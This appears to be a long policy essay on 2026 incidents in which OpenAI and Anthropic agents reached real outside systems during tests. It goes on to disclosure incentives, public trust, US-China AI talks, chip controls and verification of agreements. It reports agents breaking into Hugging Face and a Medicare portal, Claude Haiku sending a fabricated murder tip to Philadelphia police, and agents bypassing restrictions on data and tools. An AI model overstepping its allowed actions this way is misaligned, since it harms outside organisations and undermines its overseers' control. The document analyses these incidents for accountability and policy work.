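OpenAI also later had to revise a claim in its email. It had reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". That seems right, but partial information is often wrong, and a suspicious reader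 may take an honest correction as evidence that the company had lied.

### The cases Anthropic found

Two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching their records. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real outside systems. The test instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the internet.

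Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some tests. The company noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts to show METR, and then found a fourth incident from January, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. On 9 September it reported that it had found nothing else as serious.

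On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, and got around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and did not name the organisations, partly because some had asked it not to.

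The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the department involved in one incident. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields blank. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* notes that the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms.

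The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and alerted the police on 7 October. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* dates the alert to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. Anthropic and the police met on 8 October, which may explain the difference. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though most of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew of the tip.

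| | **Hugging Face** | **Medicare portal** | **Philadelphia police** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent acted** | 11–13 July | 18 June | 18 July |
| **Company found out** | 20 July | by 12 August | 28 September |
| **Company told those affected** | 20 July | 10 September | 7 October |
| **Public learned** | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 23 September | 9 October |

In August OpenAI also reported separate incidents in tests that other organisations, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had run on its models. Outside evaluators can therefore accidentally cause incidents as well as guard against them.

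### What governments and courts did

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day because it regarded the attack as a security breach. It saw no need for the same urgency when its agents misused a German wiki, which it classed as misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something its developer did not intend. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports the company's explanation that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

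On 9 October, the day of Anthropic's report, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify anyone affected by a security incident involving their models. The White House accord, signed ten days earlier, had provided only for reports to a committee of each company's board. A spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, wrote that immediate disclosure was "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

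The FTC had begun investigating Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. In mid-October it confirmed it had subpoenaed both over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

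By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly within the month. Since 2 August the EU's AI Act has let the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers the kind of testing in which the incidents happened. If they are right, the act is weakest for tests that run the most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

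On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to stop further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Lawyers might now advise AI executives to give fewer such warnings.

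Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans an AI safety law in 2027. Kwon told the Sydney inquiry that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

### Whether disclosure paid

The people affected mostly complained about the delay and the incident itself, and nobody complained that a company had come forward. Hugging Face heard within hours of OpenAI making the connection and responded with praise. Albanese softened after OpenAI apologized, and Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public* quotes him calling the company very constructive and open.

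Regulators were harder on the companies. The FTC named the two that disclosed the most, and the Commission may formally investigate the same two. This may be because their agents did the most damage, or because regulators have to start from what they know. Either way, any rival with unreported incidents will have noticed the pattern. The San Francisco lawsuit, however, names three other companies as well as these two.

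Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company D, and that if it stays silent, there is a probability q that the truth comes out anyway and costs it H. A company that thinks only of its own interests will disclose if

D < qH.

If being caught does a company three times as much harm as owning up, it is better off disclosing when the chance of being caught is above one third. In the Hugging Face case that chance was very high, because Hugging Face's own investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI's quick disclosure was sensible, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do with a secret it could keep. The Medicare and Philadelphia cases are better evidence, because neither victim had noticed anything unusual and both companies told them anyway, though not quickly. By then outside evaluators had begun reading some of the companies' records, which may have made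 the companies less confident that they could keep such incidents secret.

The formula also leaves out the decision to look for incidents. Anthropic found its milder cases because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. Suppose one company's agents cause two incidents a year and it finds 90% of them, while a careless company's agents cause five and it finds 20%. On average, the careful company will report 1.8 incidents a year and the careless one only 1. Ranking the companies by their reports would put them in the wrong order, and if regulators punish companies based on the same count, the easiest way for a company to look safe is to stop searching.

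A duty to report does not solve this, because a company cannot report what it has not found. Regulators could require companies to search for incidents, and penalise slow or missing reports more heavily than the incidents themselves. American aviation has had a similar system since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA office within ten days usually escapes a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI version would probably need similar exceptions, since few voters would accept a company escaping punishment for an attack on a hospital because it reported the attack promptly.

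### Slovic's asymmetry principle

Even a company that reports everything promptly may lose more trust from each report than it gains by being honest. Trust is easier to destroy than to create, which the psychologist Paul Slovic called the asymmetry principle. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he asked 103 college students to imagine a large nuclear power plant near their homes and rate how much each of 45 news items would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as officials lying to the government, affected trust much more than good news, such as a year without safety problems.

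Slovic gave several reasons. Bad news usually comes as a definite event, like an accident or a lie, whereas safe operation consists of many days on which nothing happens. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible. Distrust also persists because people who distrust an organisation avoid the contact that might change their minds, and interpret what they do hear with suspicion. Slovic's explanation goes further than the negativity bias that Johnson and Tierney describe, because part of the asymmetry comes from the kind of news that safety and danger produce.

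One piece of good news did have a strong effect in Slovic's study: the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. Students were much less impressed by steps the managers took on their own. If people feel the same way about AI, an apology or a voluntary framework will win back little trust, and an evaluator that can stop a test will win back more. METR can publish its disagreements with Anthropic, but it can't stop a test.

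Later research limits the asymmetry principle. The students in Slovic's study rated invented headlines, and the good and bad items were not equally significant, because a serious accident is bigger news than a year without problems. *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Perception as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) found that the asymmetry depends on how specific the information is and how dangerous people think the hazard is. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004), which surveyed British people about genetically modified food, found, as Slovic had, that bad news weighed more overall. But people with firm opinions tended to interpret events to fit them, and bad news outweighed good mainly among people in the middle.

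This suggests that the agent incidents changed some people's minds much more than others'. Someone who already thought AI companies were reckless learned little from the false murder tip, and an enthusiast could point out that the spam filter worked. The people who might have shifted are the undecided, and Australia has quite a few of them.

### What the polls measure

A JWS Research survey in August 2026 found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, while 28% were conflicted and 10% unsure. Pollsters asked the question after the Hugging Face attack became public but before Australians heard about the Medicare incident, so the results provide a baseline for the later news but cannot show its effect. The pollsters also asked about AI itself, not about the companies that make it or the officials who regulate it.

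American surveys had found widespread distrust of all three well before 2026. The longest useful series on AI itself comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether people are more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Concern is not quite the same as distrust, since a person can trust a company and still worry about losing a job to its product.

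In a Pew survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. The public therefore did not see the government as an obvious remedy for the companies' failings.

Public trust differs widely between countries. In Edelman's 2025 Trust Barometer, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but only 44% of Americans did. A high figure can reflect a good regulator, a habit of trusting the state, or reluctance to criticise the state in a survey.

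The only large shift in Pew's surveys of Americans came between December 2022 and August 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared and about three years before the agent incidents. People can become warier of AI without a scandal, because they see more of it. In 2026 the news also covered a war in which the American military used AI to select targets, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the companies' own calls to slow down. A rise in distrust over the year could come from any of these.

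Sampling error also makes polls hard to compare. Two polls of 1,000 people each must differ by more than about four percentage points to clearly rule out chance, and different wording can easily produce a bigger gap. A better method is to compare people whom a pollster happened to interview just before and just after a surprise announcement, such as Albanese's on 23 September. Researchers can also show a news report to a randomly chosen half of their subjects, which establishes cause but measures a reaction that may fade in a week.

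### When public distrust makes AI safer

Distrust can lead people to demand checks that companies would not choose for themselves. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, and 72% thought independent experts should carry out safety tests. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer to Australia to tell a committee that it accepted the idea of compulsory reporting. The company probably would not have done this if Australians had not cared about the breach.

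But distrust also makes warnings less useful. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and is sure that its developer would say so if it were. If the person thinks the developer would warn about a safe model only 10% of the time, a warning raises the estimate to 71%. If the person suspects that companies exaggerate to attract investors or to win rules that hurt competitors, and puts that figure at 80%, the estimate rises only to 24%. Even an honest company would then struggle to alert the public. Reports of incidents should be more believable because they embarrass the company, though they can also serve as advertising. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it added that models with such skills could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

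In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi and colleagues (2024) model how public trust affects regulators as well as companies. Users decide whether to use AI, developers decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. All three gradually copy whichever behaviour benefits them most. Following the rules costs developers money, and enforcing them costs regulators money, so both need an incentive. In the model, safe AI can emerge if governments reward regulators that do their job well, or if users make their trust depend on how effective the regulator is.

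A simplified version of the second shows why. Suppose a regulator earns r if everyone uses AI, because its budget and standing grow with the industry, and that proper enforcement costs k. Some users adopt AI whatever the regulator does, and others refuse it whatever the regulator does. A share d of the public is discerning, and uses AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. By enforcing them, the regulator gains the discerning users, worth dr, and pays k. It will do so if

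d ≥ k/r.

If enforcement costs 30% of what the regulator can earn, at least 30% of the public must be discerning for the regulator to have a reason to enforce the rules. People who trust every regulator or none don't count towards that share, because nothing the regulator does will change their behaviour. A campaign that turned blind trust into blanket distrust would therefore give the regulator no new reason to do its job.

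Discerning users must also be able to tell a good regulator from a bad one. If they judge correctly only three times out of four, some will use AI under a lax regulator and some will refuse it under a strict one. This halves the regulator's gain from enforcement and raises the necessary share of discerning users from 30% to 60%. If their judgment is no better than chance, no share is large enough.

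The model is much simpler than the real world. Many people use AI because their employer tells them to, and no user can opt out of an agent that breaks into a health agency's website. Regulators also answer to politicians more than to an industry's customers, which makes the government rewards in the original model at least as important. But voters can be discerning too, and they have the same difficulty finding out who is doing a good job.

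Balabanova and colleagues (2025), in *Media and Responsible AI Governance*, add journalists and other commentators who investigate developers or regulators and advise users. Good commentary can partly substitute for missing regulation, but investigating is expensive, so commentators also need an incentive to do it. Australians learned that OpenAI's email had sat unread, and how long the news took to reach the prime minister's office, because Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia, asked the government for the documents.

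## The United States and China on AI

Australia is friendly to the United States, yet it did not hear for 84 days that OpenAI's agent had broken into one of its government's websites. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, the Chinese government might take it for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in was not deliberate. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel to discuss such incidents. That month American agencies accused Chinese companies of stealing from American AI models, and in November the United States tightened its controls on chips.

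### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and no second round took place while Joe Biden was president. But when Biden met China's president, Xi Jinping, that November, the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

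As far as anyone knows, neither government had wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so they gave up little by promising not to. Neither can inspect the other's command systems. The promise covers only the final decision, and AI can do damage well before that. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China.

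President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the following week China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Both sides also promised a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (The White House, 2026) describes a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments had added "respect". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said this includes respect for the other side's core interests and major concerns, according to *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (Guangming Online, 2026).

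On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the Americans kept chip controls out of the talks, even though they were trade talks.

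Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later, and the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The governments described the results as follows.

| | **American account** | **Chinese account** |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington, September** | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents | The same dialogue and channel, but for "AI"; AI must stay under human control |
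| **Shenzhen, November** | AI must not take major military actions by itself | More coordination against AI safety risks; AI must always stay under human control |

The September wording comes from the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two texts match closely except in their name for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "AI".

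The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC about the military AI pledge the next day, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it appears in no written statement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions human control only in general terms and does not mention armed forces. Bessent's wording also varied. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" actions and operations. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has defined a major operation or explained how anyone would monitor the pledge. A commander could therefore approve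 hundreds of AI-selected targets a day without checking them and arguably still comply.

### What the incident channel leaves open

Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. The governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They have not defined an incident either. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in, or a market crash. Neither published text requires any reporting.

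In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent says the two sides still have to agree on the leading dangers, and suggests uncontrollable AI agents and non-state hackers. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two countries had scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November.

A warning is more reassuring if it arrives before the other side has discovered the problem. Suppose an American company's AI agent has got into a Chinese electricity company's systems, and officials in Beijing, knowing only this, would think an attack and an accident equally likely. A government that had ordered the attack would rarely report it first, say one time in twenty, while a government whose company had lost control of an agent might do so half the time. If Washington calls before the Chinese have found anything, the officials should lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 50%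 to about 9%. If Washington calls only after Beijing has complained, the call should reassure them very little, because an attacker would also say it was an accident.

The channel could also make an accident look more hostile than it would have looked without one. If Chinese officials expect an innocent government to warn them half the time, finding the agent without a warning raises the probability they assign to hostile intent from 50% to about 66%. Washington can pass on only what it knows, so a company that is slow to discover an incident could leave it unable to warn China in time. OpenAI took 55 days to discover that its agent had been in the Medicare portal. The Trump administration now requires companies to notify anyone affected by a security incident, but a company could do that without telling the officials who run the channel.

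Governments will also have reasons to withhold warnings. A warning can reveal what a model can do or which systems it can break into, and neither side is likely to report an accident with a secret military program. The channel will probably work best for commercial agents that stray into ordinary civilian systems, which is also the kind of incident that has happened so far.

### Chip controls

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It said China would use the chips to modernise its armed forces and monitor its own people. But a few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies like advanced chips. Chinese officials say the controls are meant to stop their country developing, and Sullivan's statement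 makes that hard to deny.

The US government has since made its security argument harder to believe. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip that export controls had banned, in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is still the best chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they order few because China is trying to build its own.

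On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts Chinese companies from renting the most advanced American chips in data centres abroad. It also increases scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips had been able to rent them, which Washington regarded as a loophole, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China.

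China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new curbs, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still met Trump at the airport with a hug. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* explains that Chinese officials attribute the curbs to divisions within the administration. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a relationship with a Chinese executive who American intelligence believes was a spy, and American officials were arguing about who had been too soft on chip exports. If Beijing blames a faction for the rule, it has less reason to think worse of Trump. But this is trust in Trump himself, and he has about two years left in office.

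Supporters of the controls often argue that a large American lead makes AI safer because the leader has room to slow down. In the security dilemma model, the controls do make restraint easier for the United States, but they also make it harder for China. With a gain from cheating, g, of 0.5 and a loss from being cheated, l, of 1, each side will hold back if it thinks the chance that the other is hostile is at most one in three. Suppose the controls give the United States such a large lead that its l falls to 0.25. It will then hold back even if it thinks that chance is as high as 67%. But China has more to lose if it cannot buy the chips to catch up, and if its l rises to 3, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance is at most 14%. China also has more reason to think the other side is hostile.

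If China would race whatever the United States did, this would not matter, and the controls would be prudent. American officials who believe China would race regardless have little reason to lift the controls. Bessent made the same assumption in November when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are already using.

### The distillation accusations

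Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies routinely distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks that company's terms of use.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September the National Security Agency and two other American agencies also accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of running "malicious campaigns". The agencies said the firms probably did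 so with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless.

The US government has a substantial reason to care if Chinese companies can copy what American models have learned. Those companies would need fewer of the chips that US export controls keep them from buying, and a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. The copying also costs American companies money.

The charge is hard to prove or disprove. An American company can see suspicious accounts sending millions of similar questions, but it can't see how the answers are used. A Chinese company could clear itself only by revealing its training data, which is one of its most valuable secrets, and no American company would show its own to a Chinese inspector. The claim about the government is even weaker, because a government can be aware of something it did not order. But that claim turned a complaint about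 six companies into one about the Chinese state, twelve days before Bessent's meeting with He.

American companies have also tried to protect themselves by blocking Chinese users, and in June 2026 foreigners of every nationality briefly lost access to Anthropic's models. Such measures prevent some copying, but they also exclude Chinese researchers who might have checked for themselves whether the American models are as dangerous as their makers say.

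### Chips that report where they are

In May 2025 American senators introduced a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require advanced chips to be able to report their location. Its supporters wanted to catch smugglers who ship chips to China through other countries. The White House's AI plan that July also recommended exploring location checks.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks of the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches, and argued that building them in would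 help hackers.

No one has published evidence of a backdoor in the H20, but the suspicion was not absurd. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of servers they thought might end up in China. The trackers were in the packaging or the servers, not in the chips, but that distinction would have done little to reassure a Chinese buyer who had just read Nvidia's denial.

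A chip can report its location without letting anyone read its data or switch it off. But the buyer has to trust the manufacturer that the chip does nothing else, because no ordinary test can rule out a hidden function. The Pentagon had the same problem with Claude, which it could test but not fully inspect. Chinese officials also had a commercial motive, since every company that gave up Nvidia's chips was a potential customer for Huawei and other Chinese makers. As with the Pentagon, it is difficult to tell how much they acted out of fear and how much out of convenience.

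The dispute has made it harder to negotiate the use of chip location reports in a safety agreement. Any agreement to limit the training of powerful models would probably need some way to find out where the chips are, and specialists have proposed location reports as one technical check. Chinese officials first encountered the idea in a bill to enforce an embargo against China. Beijing might have considered it on its merits if a joint group of engineers had suggested it for a safety agreement. An American negotiator who proposes location reports now has to deal with the fact that they would also help enforce the embargo.

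### When a company's proposal sounds like a government's

Dario Amodei's September essay, which called for companies to develop AI more slowly, came out four days after the distillation accusations. Lim and Kok quote him as writing that it would be a "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead in AI. Beijing dismissed his call for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic. China says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that would stop it catching up.

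By itself, the essay makes little sense as a plan for holding China back, because a slowdown by American companies would let Chinese companies close the gap. It makes more sense when combined with chip controls, which Amodei has supported for years, because the United States could then slow down safely while China could not speed up. An official in Beijing could dislike this arrangement without thinking Amodei dishonest. Sincere fear of AI and a sincere wish to keep China behind both lead to the same proposal, so the official cannot tell from the proposal which motive matters more.

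Officials can also mistake a company's view for its government's, much as Soviet officers probably misread the American army magazine's article on ethnic weapons. Large Chinese companies seldom publish political programmes that their government dislikes, so a Chinese reader could assume that Amodei spoke for the American government, even though Trump had rejected the slowdown and Anthropic was suing the Pentagon.

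Suspicion of American motives predates the essay. When Reuters reported in July that Washington planned AI talks, Chinese state media and commentators said that the Trump administration was afraid of losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times that Trump instead feels free to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead. The invitation is equally consistent with both explanations, so each side could keep believing the one it preferred.

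Americans are just as suspicious of Chinese proposals. Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), and it urges countries not to form closed blocs. This position could reflect a desire for fair rules, or it could reflect China's wish to regain access to chips and the fact that it has more support at the UN than among American allies. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

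The talks still went ahead a week after Amodei's essay, but all this limited what they could cover. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that subjects such as distillation and AI weapons might come up at later meetings, once the two sides have built some trust.

### What hotlines and notices did in the Cold War

War on the Rocks argues for judging the incident channel as a confidence-building measure. The channel imposes no limits, and neither government can enforce or verify its use. Several Cold War examples show what such measures can do.

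The United States and the Soviet Union set up a teleprinter hotline in June 1963, after urgent messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Israel attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why, before Soviet commanders could conclude that the United States was joining the war. An AI incident channel would have to do something similar, letting one government explain its actions before the other misreads them.

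The two governments also used the line during the 1973 war, but it did not prevent a confrontation. Moscow threatened to send troops, and the United States put its forces on a higher alert. Johnson's message had worked because it corrected a mistake, but in 1973 the Americans had understood the Soviet message correctly.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to reduce dangerous encounters between American and Soviet warships, which routinely shadowed each other at close range. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement obliged captains to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks such as aiming guns at a passing ship, and required advance notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. American naval officials credited the agreement with a large drop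 in dangerous encounters, and it survived the bad relations of the early 1980s.

It succeeded largely because it was specific. A captain knew whether he had aimed a gun at somebody. An AI equivalent might list a few systems, such as hospitals, power grids and nuclear command networks, and require each side to report any intrusion by its agents within a fixed number of hours. The comparison is imperfect because warships fly flags, whereas investigators may need weeks to find out whose agent was in a network and whether anyone sent it there.

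The Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, grew out of the Helsinki accords of 1975. Under it, the countries of Europe and North America exchange data on their armed forces, announce large exercises and accept a few inspections. In February 2022 Ukraine used its procedures to demand an explanation for the Russian troops massing on its border. Russia did not answer in the time allowed, and invaded less than two weeks later. In 2023 it stopped sharing its data. The document could not restrain a government that had decided on war, but Russia's failure to answer was a warning. War on the Rocks argues that a departure from agreed habits can serve as one.

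Contacts between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. China cancelled several military dialogues in 2022 in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and its defence minister declined a call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has tended to treat contact as a favour to withdraw when it is angry, which is when a hotline is most useful. That attitude may be changing, since the two armed forces agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

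Based on this record, the AI channel could prevent a misunderstanding over an accident if officials on both sides have the authority to respond and companies inform them in time. It will not help with disputes over chip controls or distillation, because each side already understands what the other is doing.

### Whether cooperation has to wait for a crisis

Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that AI mistakes will keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The US-Soviet hotline supports this view, since the two governments set it up only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The two-year gap after the Geneva talks also supports it, since no disaster had alarmed anyone during that time.

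Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about small steps. In Lim and Kok's article, Sun says a notification system requires the two countries only to admit that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Contact points and agreed procedures would then help them establish the facts early in a crisis. The Incidents at Sea Agreement followed years of minor collisions rather than a single disaster. The AI dialogue dates from May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

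Small steps can also achieve little. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects the channel to change little about the competition itself, and officials may come to value meetings for their own sake. But the stronger objection to waiting for a crisis is that crises do not reliably bring countries together. The missile crisis did so partly because Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed about what had nearly happened. After the Belgrade bombing, the United States blamed an out-of-date map, and the Chinese government never accepted the explanation. The episode left the two countries more suspicious of each other, and they did not agree on a defence hotline until 2008.

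An AI disaster could lead the United States and China to cooperate or to compete harder. If an agent shut down a Chinese port and both governments could quickly see that nobody had ordered it, they might both want limits on such agents. If they could not, Beijing might well conclude that it needed its own agents that could shut down American ports. A working communication channel between the two governments would make cooperation more likely, which is a good reason to agree on its procedures before a disaster happens.

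The two countries may discuss testing next. Bessent expects them to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release. In the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri thinks the dialogue should turn to what developers must do before releasing a system. Each country could try the other's tests on its own models without having to trust the other or share the results.

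## Proposals for verifying an agreement on AI

The United States and China can exchange testing methods without giving each other access to anything, but an agreement to limit AI development would require more access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, survey how each side could check on the other. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement, but also a violator willing to spend billions of dollars to evade it.

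### What a state would have to prove

Scher and Thiergart consider three things a state might have to show: where its AI chips are, that those chips are not training a model larger than the agreement allows, and that the results of its safety tests are genuine. They measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. This number is a rough proxy for how dangerous a model is, and they expect it to become rougher as better algorithms make dangerous models possible with fewer operations.

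In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, each state would declare its large data centres and what it uses them for. A state could cheat in four ways: lie about a declared computation, declare one that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices, run secret work on known chips, or build a data centre it never declares. If inspectors catch 95% of the cheating at known data centres but find only 20% of hidden ones, a sensible cheat will build a hidden one, and the whole system will be only 20% effective. The scheme covers only work that would occupy thousands of AI chips for months, so it would miss smaller projects.

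The table lists the main methods, with Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024 of how long each would take to get ready.

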